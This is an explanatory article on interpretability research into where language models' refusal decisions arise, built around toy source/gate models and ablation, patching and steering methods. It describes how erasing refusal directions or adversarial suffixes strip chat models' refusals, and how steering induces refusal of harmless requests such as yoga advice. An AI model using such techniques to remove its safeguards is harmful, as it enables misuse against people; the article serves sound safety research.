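# Telling where a language model's safety decision originates from where it is gated

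## Ablation, patching and steering: the basic tools

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusal is a convenient safety behavior to study because it is easy to see. The model either answers or produces a phrase like "I cannot help with that". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, look for the parts of a model that cause refusals. They mostly do this by switching off a part, swapping its contents or adding something to it while the model runs, and then checking whether the refusals stop or start.

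Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, used ablation on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The unmodified model answered about 4 percent of the harmful requests in their tests. When they disabled one attention head per request, choosing the head whose loss changed the output most, the model answered 64 percent. Each head holds about 0.006 percent of the model's parameters.

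Two explanations fit. The head may be a *source*, a component whose output carries the information that settles the decision for a given request. It would then work out that a request is harmful, and nothing else in the model would supply that information. Or the head may be a *gate*, a component whose state determines whether a signal computed elsewhere takes effect. Other components would then recognize the harm, and refusal would be a *hidden behavior*, absent from the output but able to return without new learning once someone restores a later or parallel part.

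Zhou and colleagues favor the first reading and describe such heads as feature extractors for safety. They found that blurring a head's attention, so that it could no longer pick out particular words, did more damage than shrinking its output. This suggests that the head picks up information from the prompt. But a gate may also need a cue from the prompt, so the result doesn't rule out the second reading.

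### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. This running vector is the *residual stream*. It starts out as a representation of the token alone, and every layer then adds its output to it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, one layer changes the vector x at a token in two steps:

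x̃ = x + Attn(x at this and all earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention step has several heads, each of which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and has many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. *Activations* are the internal values the model computes on a given prompt.

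A late component therefore reads the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, and its output may mostly pass on what they computed. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a module can look decisive in activation experiments merely because it aggregates or amplifies upstream signals.

Many properties of a prompt show up as *directions* in the space of these vectors. Researchers usually find a direction by averaging the activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. The *refusal direction* separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers, and Arditi and colleagues could stop 13 chat models from refusing by erasing it. A separate *harmfulness direction* tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. A model could in principle strongly represent a request as harmful without activating the refusal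 direction at all.

### Ablation

*Ablation* means replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another prompt. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this also removes the component's contribution through later layers. A large effect may therefore arise several steps downstream.

Zero ablation, the simplest version, sets a component's output to zero to test what happens when it contributes nothing. But zero is an arbitrary value for the rest of the model, a criticism that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes of its own main method. If a head normally writes a large constant, removing that constant may break things unrelated to the behavior under study. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps the constant and removes what is specific to the current prompt, so it tests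 whether the prompt-specific part matters.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, which tests whether the behavior depends on information that differs between the two prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes random donor prompts from matched ones, which preserve most of what the two prompts share. A matched value also adds information. When *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the methods on one model, the matched swap reduced accuracy the most because it gave the model evidence for the wrong answer.

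Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. They used pairs of true and false statements and neurons that carry the model's verdict on them. Call the neuron's activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. The midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 contains nothing that distinguishes the pair. Overwriting the activation with a value v then amounts to a dose

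λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

where 1 leaves the model as it was, 0 removes the distinguishing signal, and −1 replaces it with the opposite one. Suppose a neuron stands at 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Swapping in the partner's value gives −1. An average of 3.5 gives 0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. Zero gives −3, so the supposed removal pushes toward the opposite verdict with three times the normal strength. Two papers that both report "ablating" a refusal component may have done quite different things to it.

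An ablation can also understate a component's role, because other components sometimes offset part of the loss (*self-repair*).

*Directional ablation* leaves the components alone and removes from the activations only their part along one chosen direction. For an activation h and a direction r of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that part. If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the part of h at right angles to r is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token so that no component can pass information along r. This tests whether a behavior depends on that direction. It is still a form of zeroing, so the same doubt applies about whether zero is neutral. It also doesn't show what determines the value along r. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model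 Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) notes that erasing the refusal direction shows how easily refusal can be removed, but not what information the refusal decision was based on.

### Activation interchange

In *activation interchange*, also called activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt with a component's activation taken from another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but takes the activation at one layer and token from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. (Patching papers often call the donor prompt the "source", which has nothing to do with a source in the sense above.)

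For refusal, the pair consists of a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording, and activations can be copied in either direction. Copying an activation from the harmless run into the harmful run tests whether the original activation was necessary, meaning that the refusal weakens without it. Copying from the harmful run into the harmless run tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce a refusal where there was none. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to the method, call the first procedure noising and the second denoising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric.

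Their example uses two logic gates, AND and OR. Suppose a refusal needs both A and B. Removing either one from the harmful run stops the refusal, but adding only one to the harmless run does nothing because the other is still missing. If A or B alone is enough, removing one does nothing, while adding one causes a refusal. The AND case shows that a patch can carry relevant information and still leave the output unchanged. An unchanged output therefore doesn't establish that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, as *PatchLens* says it does.

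A positive result shows that an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, but the component that produced it may be a relay rather than the source. An activation from the harmful run already reflects everything that earlier components computed on that prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model in which restoring one late neuron restores the whole behavior, although the neuron depends on an earlier head for half of its input. The measured effect can also depend on the state of other components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this dependence can hide a component or inflate its importance.

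### Steering and rescue

*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs: h′ = h + αr, where α sets the strength. It tests whether the presence of a signal at that point is enough to cause the behavior. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction while the model processed harmless instructions, the model refused them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and called yoga potentially harmful. Because the researcher supplies the vector, success shows how later layers respond to it but very little about which components normally produce it.

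In a *rescue test*, the researcher disables one component, adds a signal somewhere else, and checks whether the behavior returns. If it does, the part of the model after the added signal must still work without the disabled component.

### Probes, attribution and features

The remaining tools read from the model without changing it. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as "this request is harmful", from a model's activations. A probe can show that the information is there in readable form, but *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this doesn't show that the model uses it.

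A probe's accuracy needs a control. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found that probes for politically sensitive prompts could reach 100 percent accuracy, but so could probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. The two differed only when tested on a political topic missing from their training data, where the real probes kept 91 to 100 percent accuracy and the shuffled ones fell to chance.

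*Direct logit attribution* measures how far a component's own output pushes the final token scores, ignoring its effect through later components. It works because the final vector is a sum and the scores are close to a linear function of it. For a component that writes along a vector w with activation a, and two answers whose output vectors are u₁ and u₂, the attribution is a × w·(u₁ − u₂). Because the measure covers only direct effects on the scores, a component that acts early and through others will score low. The head that Frank identified as starting the refusal process in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, ranked only 149th of 1,152 heads by this measure on the first set of prompts, and 292nd on a larger one.

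Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for units that are easier to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which may be active at once. A *transcoder* uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, which makes it easier to follow how one feature feeds into another. Both show which recognizable patterns are active on a prompt. Nam and colleagues class sparse autoencoder findings as correlational, and transcoder features also give only correlational evidence until someone intervenes on them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) selects transcoder features by direct logit attribution and then ablates and patches them.

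### Triggers, amplifiers and the word "gate"

A component can have more than one role. A *trigger* is a gate that also reads the signal and starts later components, so it is partly a relay. The attention head that Frank studied in Qwen3-8B is a trigger. On sensitive prompts it attends mostly to the sensitive word, and disabling it weakens the direct contribution of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Frank calls it a gate and specifies that it is an upstream trigger rather than a self-contained refusal mechanism. Frank's procedure identifies a trigger by a positive effect in both directions of activation interchange.

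An *amplifier* is a later component that strengthens a signal it did not start. Frank's candidates are heads that matter when removed from the sensitive run but do little when inserted into the harmless run. Ordinary interchange can fail to distinguish an amplifier from a component that simply passes the signal along. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for this, in which the swapped activation reaches only one chosen later component. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect if B only boosts A's signal, but none if A acts solely through B.

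The literature uses "gate" in at least three ways, and only one of them matches the definition above.

The first kind of gate is a multiplier that the analyst inserts. Nam and colleagues multiply the output of every attention head by a number between 0 and 1 and fit those numbers to a task. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* uses only 0 or 1, which is the same as zero ablation. These gates are part of the experiment, and every head gets one regardless of what it does.

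In the second use, "gate" means a model component that researchers have shown to act as a switch. Examples are Frank's head and the gate features in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which maintain a default "No" when someone asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The evidence for these gate features includes their link to upstream features, since ablating the earlier features that normally suppress the main gate roughly doubled its activation.

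The third use is a loose description of refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, write that refusal as a whole acts as a gating mechanism, and Reblitz-Richardson calls the refusal direction itself "the refusal gate". *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) claims to confirm a "refusal gate" on top of an otherwise capable model, because ablating 0.1 percent of MLP activations cut refusals by more than half in six of eight models, whose answers stayed coherent. The coherent answers show that the ablation spared the models' general abilities. But ablating the neurons that produce the harm signal could have given the same results, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal came from somewhere else.

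## Why a single ablation cannot tell a source from a gate

A toy model with made-up numbers shows why an experiment like that leaves the question open. The model has two parts. A detector outputs d = 4 on a harmful request and d = 0 on a harmless one. A gate is either open (c = 1) or closed (c = 0), and in normal operation it stays open for every request. The model refuses when the score

R = c·d − 2

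is above zero. A harmful request gives 1·4 − 2 = 2, so the model refuses. A harmless one gives −2, so it answers.

Suppose a researcher sets each part to zero in turn on a harmful request. Zeroing the detector gives R = 1·0 − 2 = −2, and zeroing the gate gives R = 0·4 − 2 = −2. The refusal disappears both times and the scores are identical, but only the model with the zeroed gate still detects the harm. Its detector still outputs 4, so reopening the gate restores the refusal.

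Both parts therefore count as necessary for refusal under the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety. Based on *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues would say that the ablations establish each part's causal relevance but not its causal role.

A component of a language model could also be neither source nor gate, and matter only because its sudden absence disrupts the components that do produce or gate the decision. Neuroscience offers an example. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, yet singing recovers after a permanent lesion there. The sudden silencing affects singing by disturbing circuits further along.

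### Ablating both parts together

An obvious next step is to look at all four combinations.

| | Detector active (d = 4) | Detector silent (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate open (c = 1) | R = 2 | R = −2 |
| Gate closed (c = 0) | R = −2 | R = −2 |

The interaction between two parts is the amount by which the effect of one depends on the state of the other. The detector changes R by 4 when the gate is open and by 0 when it is closed, so the interaction is 4. The gate also changes R by 4 when the detector is active and by 0 when it is silent, which gives the same interaction. The two calculations always agree because the interaction is R(both on) − R(only one on) − R(only the other on) + R(neither on), and swapping the two parts leaves that expression unchanged.

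The same symmetry appears in other sciences. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* describes it for childhood and adult nutrition as causes of type II diabetes. In genetics, *From Classical Genetics to Quantitative Genetics to Systems Biology* notes that a statistical interaction term covers gene pairs whether or not one gene controls the other. Likewise, a large interaction between two components of a language model shows that they work together, but not which one is the gate.

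Psychologists' distinction between moderators and mediators seems to fit here. *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986) separated these two roles, which psychologists often confused. A moderator changes the strength or direction of the relation between a cause and an outcome. A mediator lies on the path between them and accounts for the relation. In one of the paper's examples, loud noise harmed people's performance on a task only when it came at unpredictable times, so loudness is the cause and predictability is the moderator. In the toy model, harm in the request is the cause, the detector mediates its effect on refusal, and the gate moderates the detector's effect.

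Baron and Kenny test for a moderator by looking for an interaction, but by that test the detector and the gate moderate each other's effects equally. Which one is called the moderator depends on which variable the researcher picked as the cause before running the analysis.

Study design can also create an apparent asymmetry. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* distinguishes changing two things jointly from changing one thing and comparing its effect across existing groups. For example, a study might compare the effect of attending religious services on people born in Australia and people born in Egypt, without intervening on birthplace. A similar study of a language model might remove a detector on both ordinary prompts and jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusal) and find an effect only on the ordinary ones. A closed gate on the jailbreak prompts would explain the result,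 but so might any other difference between the two sets of prompts.

### Two differences that an ablation ignores

In the toy model, one difference between the detector and the gate is that only the detector varies with the request. Activation interchange reveals this difference. Putting the harmless value d = 0 into a harmful run stops the refusal, and putting d = 4 into a harmless run causes one. Swapping the gate's state has no effect, because c is 1 in both runs.

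*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states the general rule for an idealized network. Patching a component changes the output in proportion to the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, while ablating it changes the output in proportion to its absolute value on one input. The gate's value is 1 on both inputs, so patching it has no effect, but zero ablation does. Mean ablation of the gate also has no effect, because its average is 1. Mean ablation of the detector does stop the refusal, because the detector's average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests is 2, which gives R = 0.

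A component that matters under zero ablation but not under interchange is therefore a candidate gate. It may not be one, because the pattern also fits any component the model always needs, such as one that keeps its sentences grammatical.

An interchange that moves d = 4 into the harmless run shows only that the detector is sufficient given everything else in that run, including an open gate. If the gate were closed, the same patch would do nothing. This result is much weaker than sufficiency as defined in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which requires the behavior to occur when only that component is active and names interchange as the test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a successful patch identifies one way to control the behavior, and that other components may control it equally well.

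The other difference is order, because the gate acts on the signal after the detector has produced it. Suppose a researcher can add a signal at two places, s₁ between the detector and the gate and s₂ after the gate:

R = c·(d + s₁) + s₂ − 2

With the gate closed on a harmful request, adding 4 before the gate gives 0·(4 + 4) − 2 = −2, and the model still answers. Adding 4 after the gate gives 0 + 4 − 2 = 2, and the refusal returns. With the detector disabled and the gate open, adding 4 at either place gives 2, so the refusal returns both times. Only the addition before the gate distinguishes the two cases, because adding 4 after the gate restores the refusal in both.

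To learn whether the detector still works, the researcher has to read d directly or reopen the gate.

### How geneticists put genes in order

Geneticists face the same problem when two mutations cause the same defect. Leon Avery and Steven Wasserman published rules for handling it in 1992. According to *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data*, they treated a signal and two genes as either on or off, and compared single and double mutants to work out which gene acts first and whether it activates or represses the other.

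Roundworms (*C. elegans*) that lose much of the function of any one of three genes, let-23, let-60 or lin-45, fail to develop a vulva. Double mutants have the same defect as single mutants, so combining two losses doesn't reveal the order in which the genes act. The toy model's −2 shows the same pattern. But another mutation leaves let-60 permanently active, and worms with it develop extra vulval tissue. The extra tissue still appears when geneticists combine this mutation with the loss of let-23, but not when they combine it with the loss of lin-45. So let-60 acts after let-23 and before lin-45. The permanently active gene corresponds to the added signal, since it makes up for damage earlier in the pathway but not later.

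The method has conditions that carry over to language models. The mutation should remove the gene's function entirely, because a partly working gene can give a mixed or misleading result. An ablation that leaves half of a signal in place has the same problem. The pathway should also be a single line without parallel branches, and the geneticist has to know what sort of pathway it is. A double mutant usually looks like the mutant of the later gene if the genes switch each other on and off, but like the mutant of the earlier gene if each step works on the product of the step before. For example, worms need ced-3 to kill certain cells and ced-1 to clear away the corpses, so a worm lacking both genes looks like a ced-3 mutant, with no corpses to clear.

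A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so researchers can rule out a head in layer 20 influencing a head in layer 10 at the same token. But they can't tell from the order alone whether the layer 20 head reads anything the layer 10 head wrote.

### A gate that reads the signal

The toy model is harder to analyze if the gate has a trigger and opens only when the d it receives is at least 2. A harmful request gives d = 4 and c = 1, so R = 2. A harmless one gives d = 0 and c = 0, so R = −2. Ablating either part on a harmful request still gives R = −2, but both parts now vary with the request.

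Interchange can still tell the detector from the trigger if the trigger only lets the signal through and the signal itself travels by a separate path. Putting the harmless value c = 0 into the harmful run stops the refusal, but putting the harmful value c = 1 into the harmless run gives 1·0 − 2 = −2, so the model still doesn't refuse. Swapping the detector's value stops the refusal in the harmful run and causes one in the harmless run, where the trigger opens in response to the inserted 4.

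If the signal travels through the trigger, the two interchange tests can't distinguish the trigger from the detector. The trigger's own output is then 4 on a harmful request, and inserting that output into a harmless run causes a refusal, so the trigger passes both tests just as the detector does. Adding the signal before the trigger does distinguish them, because this restores refusal when the detector is disabled but not when the trigger is disabled.

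This trigger is both a mediator and a moderator. Baron and Kenny recommend that a moderator be uncorrelated with the cause whose effect it changes, so that the interaction is easy to interpret. Here they are perfectly correlated, because every ordinary request gives either d = 4 with c = 1 or d = 0 with c = 0. No amount of data from the unmodified model could separate the two contributions.

Interventions can separate a source from a gate, but the answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated with a certain drug. For this patient, the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Pearl defines the natural direct effect as the result of giving the drug while keeping aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the result of withholding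 the drug but giving the aspirin the patient would have taken with it. The patient recovers in neither case.

The trigger whose signal travels past it has the same structure, with d as the drug and c as the aspirin. Going from a harmless to a harmful request changes R by 4. Changing only d, with c kept at its harmless value, leaves R at 0·4 − 2 = −2, so the direct effect is 0. Changing only c leaves R at 1·0 − 2 = −2, so the indirect effect is also 0. The direct and indirect effects therefore don't add up to the total effect.

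In the other direction, from harmful to harmless, the total is −4. Changing either c or d alone also gives −4, so each seems to account for the whole effect. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems, but a product like c·d isn't linear, so no fixed percentage of the refusal comes from the trigger.

Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter sets the aspirin to a chosen level. In the toy model, this effect is 4 with the gate held open and 0 with it held shut. A reported figure for how much of an effect a component carries measures only one of these effects, and readers need to know which.

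### A second detector in parallel

Now return to the gate that is always open and add a second detector. Both detectors output 4 on harmful requests, and the gate passes on whichever output is larger:

R = c·max(d₁, d₂) − 2

Removing either detector alone leaves R at 2, while closing the gate lowers it to −2. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would find the gate, miss both detectors, and might well report the gate as the origin of refusal. When the sources are redundant and the gate isn't, single ablations are biased toward finding the gate.

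Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this is a general weakness of ablation studies. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Mueller recommends inserting activations as well as removing them, and counting a component as a cause if either procedure changes the behavior. In the toy model, inserting d₁ = 4 into a harmless run causes a refusal, so the first detector counts as a cause.

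The detector and the gate form an AND circuit, and the two detectors form an OR circuit. Studying a model that contains both kinds requires patching in both directions. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) tells the kinds apart by comparing the two results. Connections that show up only when patching toward the harmless state belong to an AND circuit.

Automated searches can add another error. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores components one at a time and drops from its list each one that makes no difference, but leaves it restored. In the toy model with one detector, the search could start from a harmless request and a closed gate. If it opens the gate first, the model still doesn't refuse, so the search drops the gate from its list but leaves it open. Restoring the detector then makes the model refuse, and the search attributes the refusal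 to the detector alone. If it had restored the detector first, it would have attributed the refusal to the gate alone.

It is unclear how often language models contain truly redundant sources. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy of this kind in a large model, and that contributions usually add up. If the gate passed on the sum of the two detectors, R would be 6 on a harmful request and would fall to 2 without one of them. The model would still refuse, but anyone who measured R instead of counting refusals would see the drop.

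Researchers had already found backup components, which become active only after another component fails. Measurements on an intact model can provably miss them. Removing components together is one remedy. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which silencing a movement-planning area in one half of the brain displaced its activity only briefly. When the experimenters silenced the area in both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement.

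### What each test predicts

An amplifier can also look like a gate, because removing it can stop a refusal, as closing a gate does. Suppose the amplifier reads the signal that comes through the gate and adds the same amount again, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 5. A harmful request with a signal of 4 then scores 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. Without the amplifier, the score is 4 − 5 = −1 and the refusal stops. Adding 4 to the signal before the gate restores the refusal, since 8 − 5 = 3, but no signal, however strong, would restore it if the gate were closed. Inserting the amplifier's output of 4 into a harmless run raises the score only from −5 to −1, which isn't enough for a refusal.

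The table lists the results the toy models predict for each kind of component. "Before the gate" means between the detector and the gate or trigger.

| Test | Source | Gate | Trigger | Amplifier | Redundant source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero on a harmful request | Refusal stops | Refusal stops | Refusal stops | Refusal weakens or stops | No change |
| Insert its harmless value into a harmful run | Refusal stops | No change | Refusal stops | Refusal weakens or stops | No change |
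| Insert its harmful value into a harmless run | Refusal starts | No change | Refusal starts only if the signal travels through it | Score rises, often without a refusal | Refusal starts |
| Disable it and add a signal before the gate | Refusal returns | Still no refusal | Still no refusal | Refusal returns if the signal is strong enough | Refusal never stopped |
| Disable it and add a signal after the gate | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Refusal returns if the signal is strong enough | Refusal never stopped |
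| Disable it and read the harm signal before the gate | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present |

Zero ablation gives the same result for a source, a gate and a trigger, and sometimes for an amplifier. Adding an interchange test identifies the always-open gate. A trigger that carries the signal still looks like a source until someone tries a rescue before it or reads the signal there.

These predictions assume that the researcher disables the component completely, that the added signal has a form later layers can use, and that no backup component takes over. If any of these assumptions is false, a row can be misleading. For example, a signal added before the gate in the wrong form would fail even if the disabled component was the source. Components may also combine roles or change them from one request to another.

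### An origin is relative to a contrast

So far we have called the detector the source because we were comparing a harmful request with a harmless one. If we instead give the same harmful request to two copies of the toy model, one with the gate open and one with it closed, the first refuses and the second answers. The detector outputs 4 in both, so it can't explain the difference. The difference comes from c, so whatever sets c is the source in this comparison.

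The question "Where does the refusal come from?" is therefore incomplete, because it can mean two things. It can mean why the model refused this request and not a harmless one, which depends on how the model recognizes harm. It can also mean why the model refused this request instead of answering it, which depends on what the model does with harm it has recognized. Recognizing harm and acting on it can have different sources.

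Every activation interchange experiment contrasts two prompts, so it misses components that behave the same way on both. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with one prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and another about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that process the person's identity, but not components that represent that the answer should be a country. Pairs of harmful and harmless requests will likewise miss any component that refusal needs but that behaves the same way on both requests.

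There is some evidence that the source and the gate are separate in real models. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) distinguishes detecting a concept, routing it to a policy and producing the output. Frank reports that probes identified politically sensitive prompts with 94 to 99 percent accuracy in four models, although the models handled Chinese political topics very differently. Among the outputs that people reviewed, 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's contained propaganda, while 88 percent of GLM-4-9B's were accurate.

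So a failure to detect the topic probably doesn't explain the difference between those two models. But the models might represent the topic differently, and part of the difference in behavior could originate in those representations.

A contrast also doesn't establish how far back to look. The detector gets its 4 from earlier components, which depend on still earlier ones, back to the words of the prompt. Mueller describes a circuit in a small language model, Pythia 70M, that continues numbered lists. One feature in it, which promotes the next number, appeared to have no inputs because the search kept only components that affected the final output. When Mueller made that feature the target of the search, a chain of earlier features appeared. Features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

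Tracing backward one link at a time can also mislead, because dependence isn't always transitive. Suppose an early component that responds to one alarming word raises d from 3 to 4. The detector's output depends on that component, and the refusal depends on the detector. But without the early component, R is still 3 − 2 = 1, and the model refuses anyway. In Mueller's illustration, a hiker sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never fallen.

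For refusal, a sensible place to stop tracing the decision back is the earliest component whose output separates harmful requests from harmless ones across many topics and wordings. Earlier components mostly respond to particular words, and removing one would change the decision on only a few prompts.

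## Removing refusal directions, heads and neurons

Much of the research on what causes refusal inside a model starts from Arditi and colleagues' experiments on the refusal direction. They tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at every layer and at several token positions. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when erased and caused them when added, provided it changed little else. In tests on new prompts, the unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Erasing the direction cut the refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions.

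This procedure selects a direction for the same effects that the test measures. The test uses new prompts, so it isn't circular, but it shows only that each model has at least one direction with these effects. There may be others. Arditi and colleagues also see the result as an existence proof.

### What "mediated by" establishes

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but either a source or a gate would pass their two tests. The earlier toy model refuses if R = c·d − 2 is above zero. This time, a harmless request gives a weak harm signal, d = 0.5, and the gate c, normally 1, can take any value.

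| | If the direction carries the harm signal d | If the direction carries the gate's setting c |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, unmodified | 1·4 − 2 = 2, refuses | 1·4 − 2 = 2, refuses |
| Harmful request, direction erased | 1·0 − 2 = −2, answers | 0·4 − 2 = −2, answers |
| Harmless request, unmodified | 1·0.5 − 2 = −1.5, answers | 1·0.5 − 2 = −1.5, answers |
| Harmless request, direction added | 1·(0.5 + 4) − 2 = 2.5, refuses | (1 + 5)·0.5 − 2 = 1, refuses |

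A direction that only relays the signal after the gate would also pass the test. Gemma 7B's refusal to discuss yoga fits either column. The added vector may have given the model a false harm signal or made it overreact to the slight risk of a strained muscle, which the model mentioned in its reply.

So "mediated by" means that refusal of these requests depends on the direction and that later layers respond to it. It doesn't specify what sets the value along the direction, but two other experiments in the same paper provide more evidence about that.

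An adversarial suffix is a string of apparently meaningless text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, stops a model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix lowered the activation along the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless instructions, while a random suffix of the same length left the activation high. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they attended to the suffix instead. This suggests that the direction collects the output of heads that attend to the request, in which case the decision starts further upstream.

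The other experiment used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9 percent of them when the prompt contained only the request. Adding Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, reduced this to 4.4 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 61.0 to 6.9 percent. Qwen 7B's system prompt has no such guidance, and adding it hardly changed the rate (74.8 percent without it and 79.2 percent with it).

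Arditi and colleagues suspect that the models can still follow instructions after the intervention. If so, the Llama-2 models could still detect that the requests were harmful, and a sentence in the prompt could bring back their hidden caution. That would be evidence that the refusal direction is not the only carrier of the harm signal. But every request in the test was harmful, so a model that had become unhelpful about everything under that system prompt would have scored just as low. Ruling this out would require testing harmless requests.

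### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, they found cones of refusal directions, which are sets of directions formed by mixing a few basis directions in positive amounts. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions that still controlled refusal, although more samples failed as the number of dimensions grew.

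Finding several refusal directions does not necessarily mean that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Even two directions at right angles can affect each other, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased a direction at right angles to the averaged refusal direction, the averaged one also weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, called representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

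Several directions met this condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, though each new one had a smaller effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several together produced more harmful answers than erasing one, and erasing four or more had a larger effect than erasing the averaged direction.

These results are evidence against fully redundant sources, since erasing one such source would change nothing. They fit better with contributions that add up toward a threshold, or with different directions mattering for different requests. All the directions could still feed a single gate, because the independence condition covers only how strongly each direction is present.

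An optimized vector might exploit a weakness that no real prompt would trigger. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes bypassed refusal 36 percent of the time, about as often as erasing the direction did. So text can move the model along that direction, but the search also rewarded suffixes for making the model start a compliant answer, and some may have worked in another way.

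Some models may have no single direction of this kind. Reblitz-Richardson tried erasing three directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Erasing the direction found at the end of the prompt turned 4 percent of refusals into coherent answers, and erasing the one from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Erasing the third, which was averaged over the reasoning, removed 88 percent of refusals, but only because it made the output incoherent.

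Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, including refusals of help with crimes, hate speech, incomplete questions and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. Some directions were nearly identical, such as those for crime and hate speech, which had a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Others were nearly perpendicular, such as those for incomplete questions and wrongly refused harmless requests (−0.06).

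Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. Gemma refused every prompt when steered strongly along the crime direction, and all the harmful prompts and 97 of the harmless ones when steered strongly along the humanizing direction. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Humanizing directions led the model to stress that it isn't human, while directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

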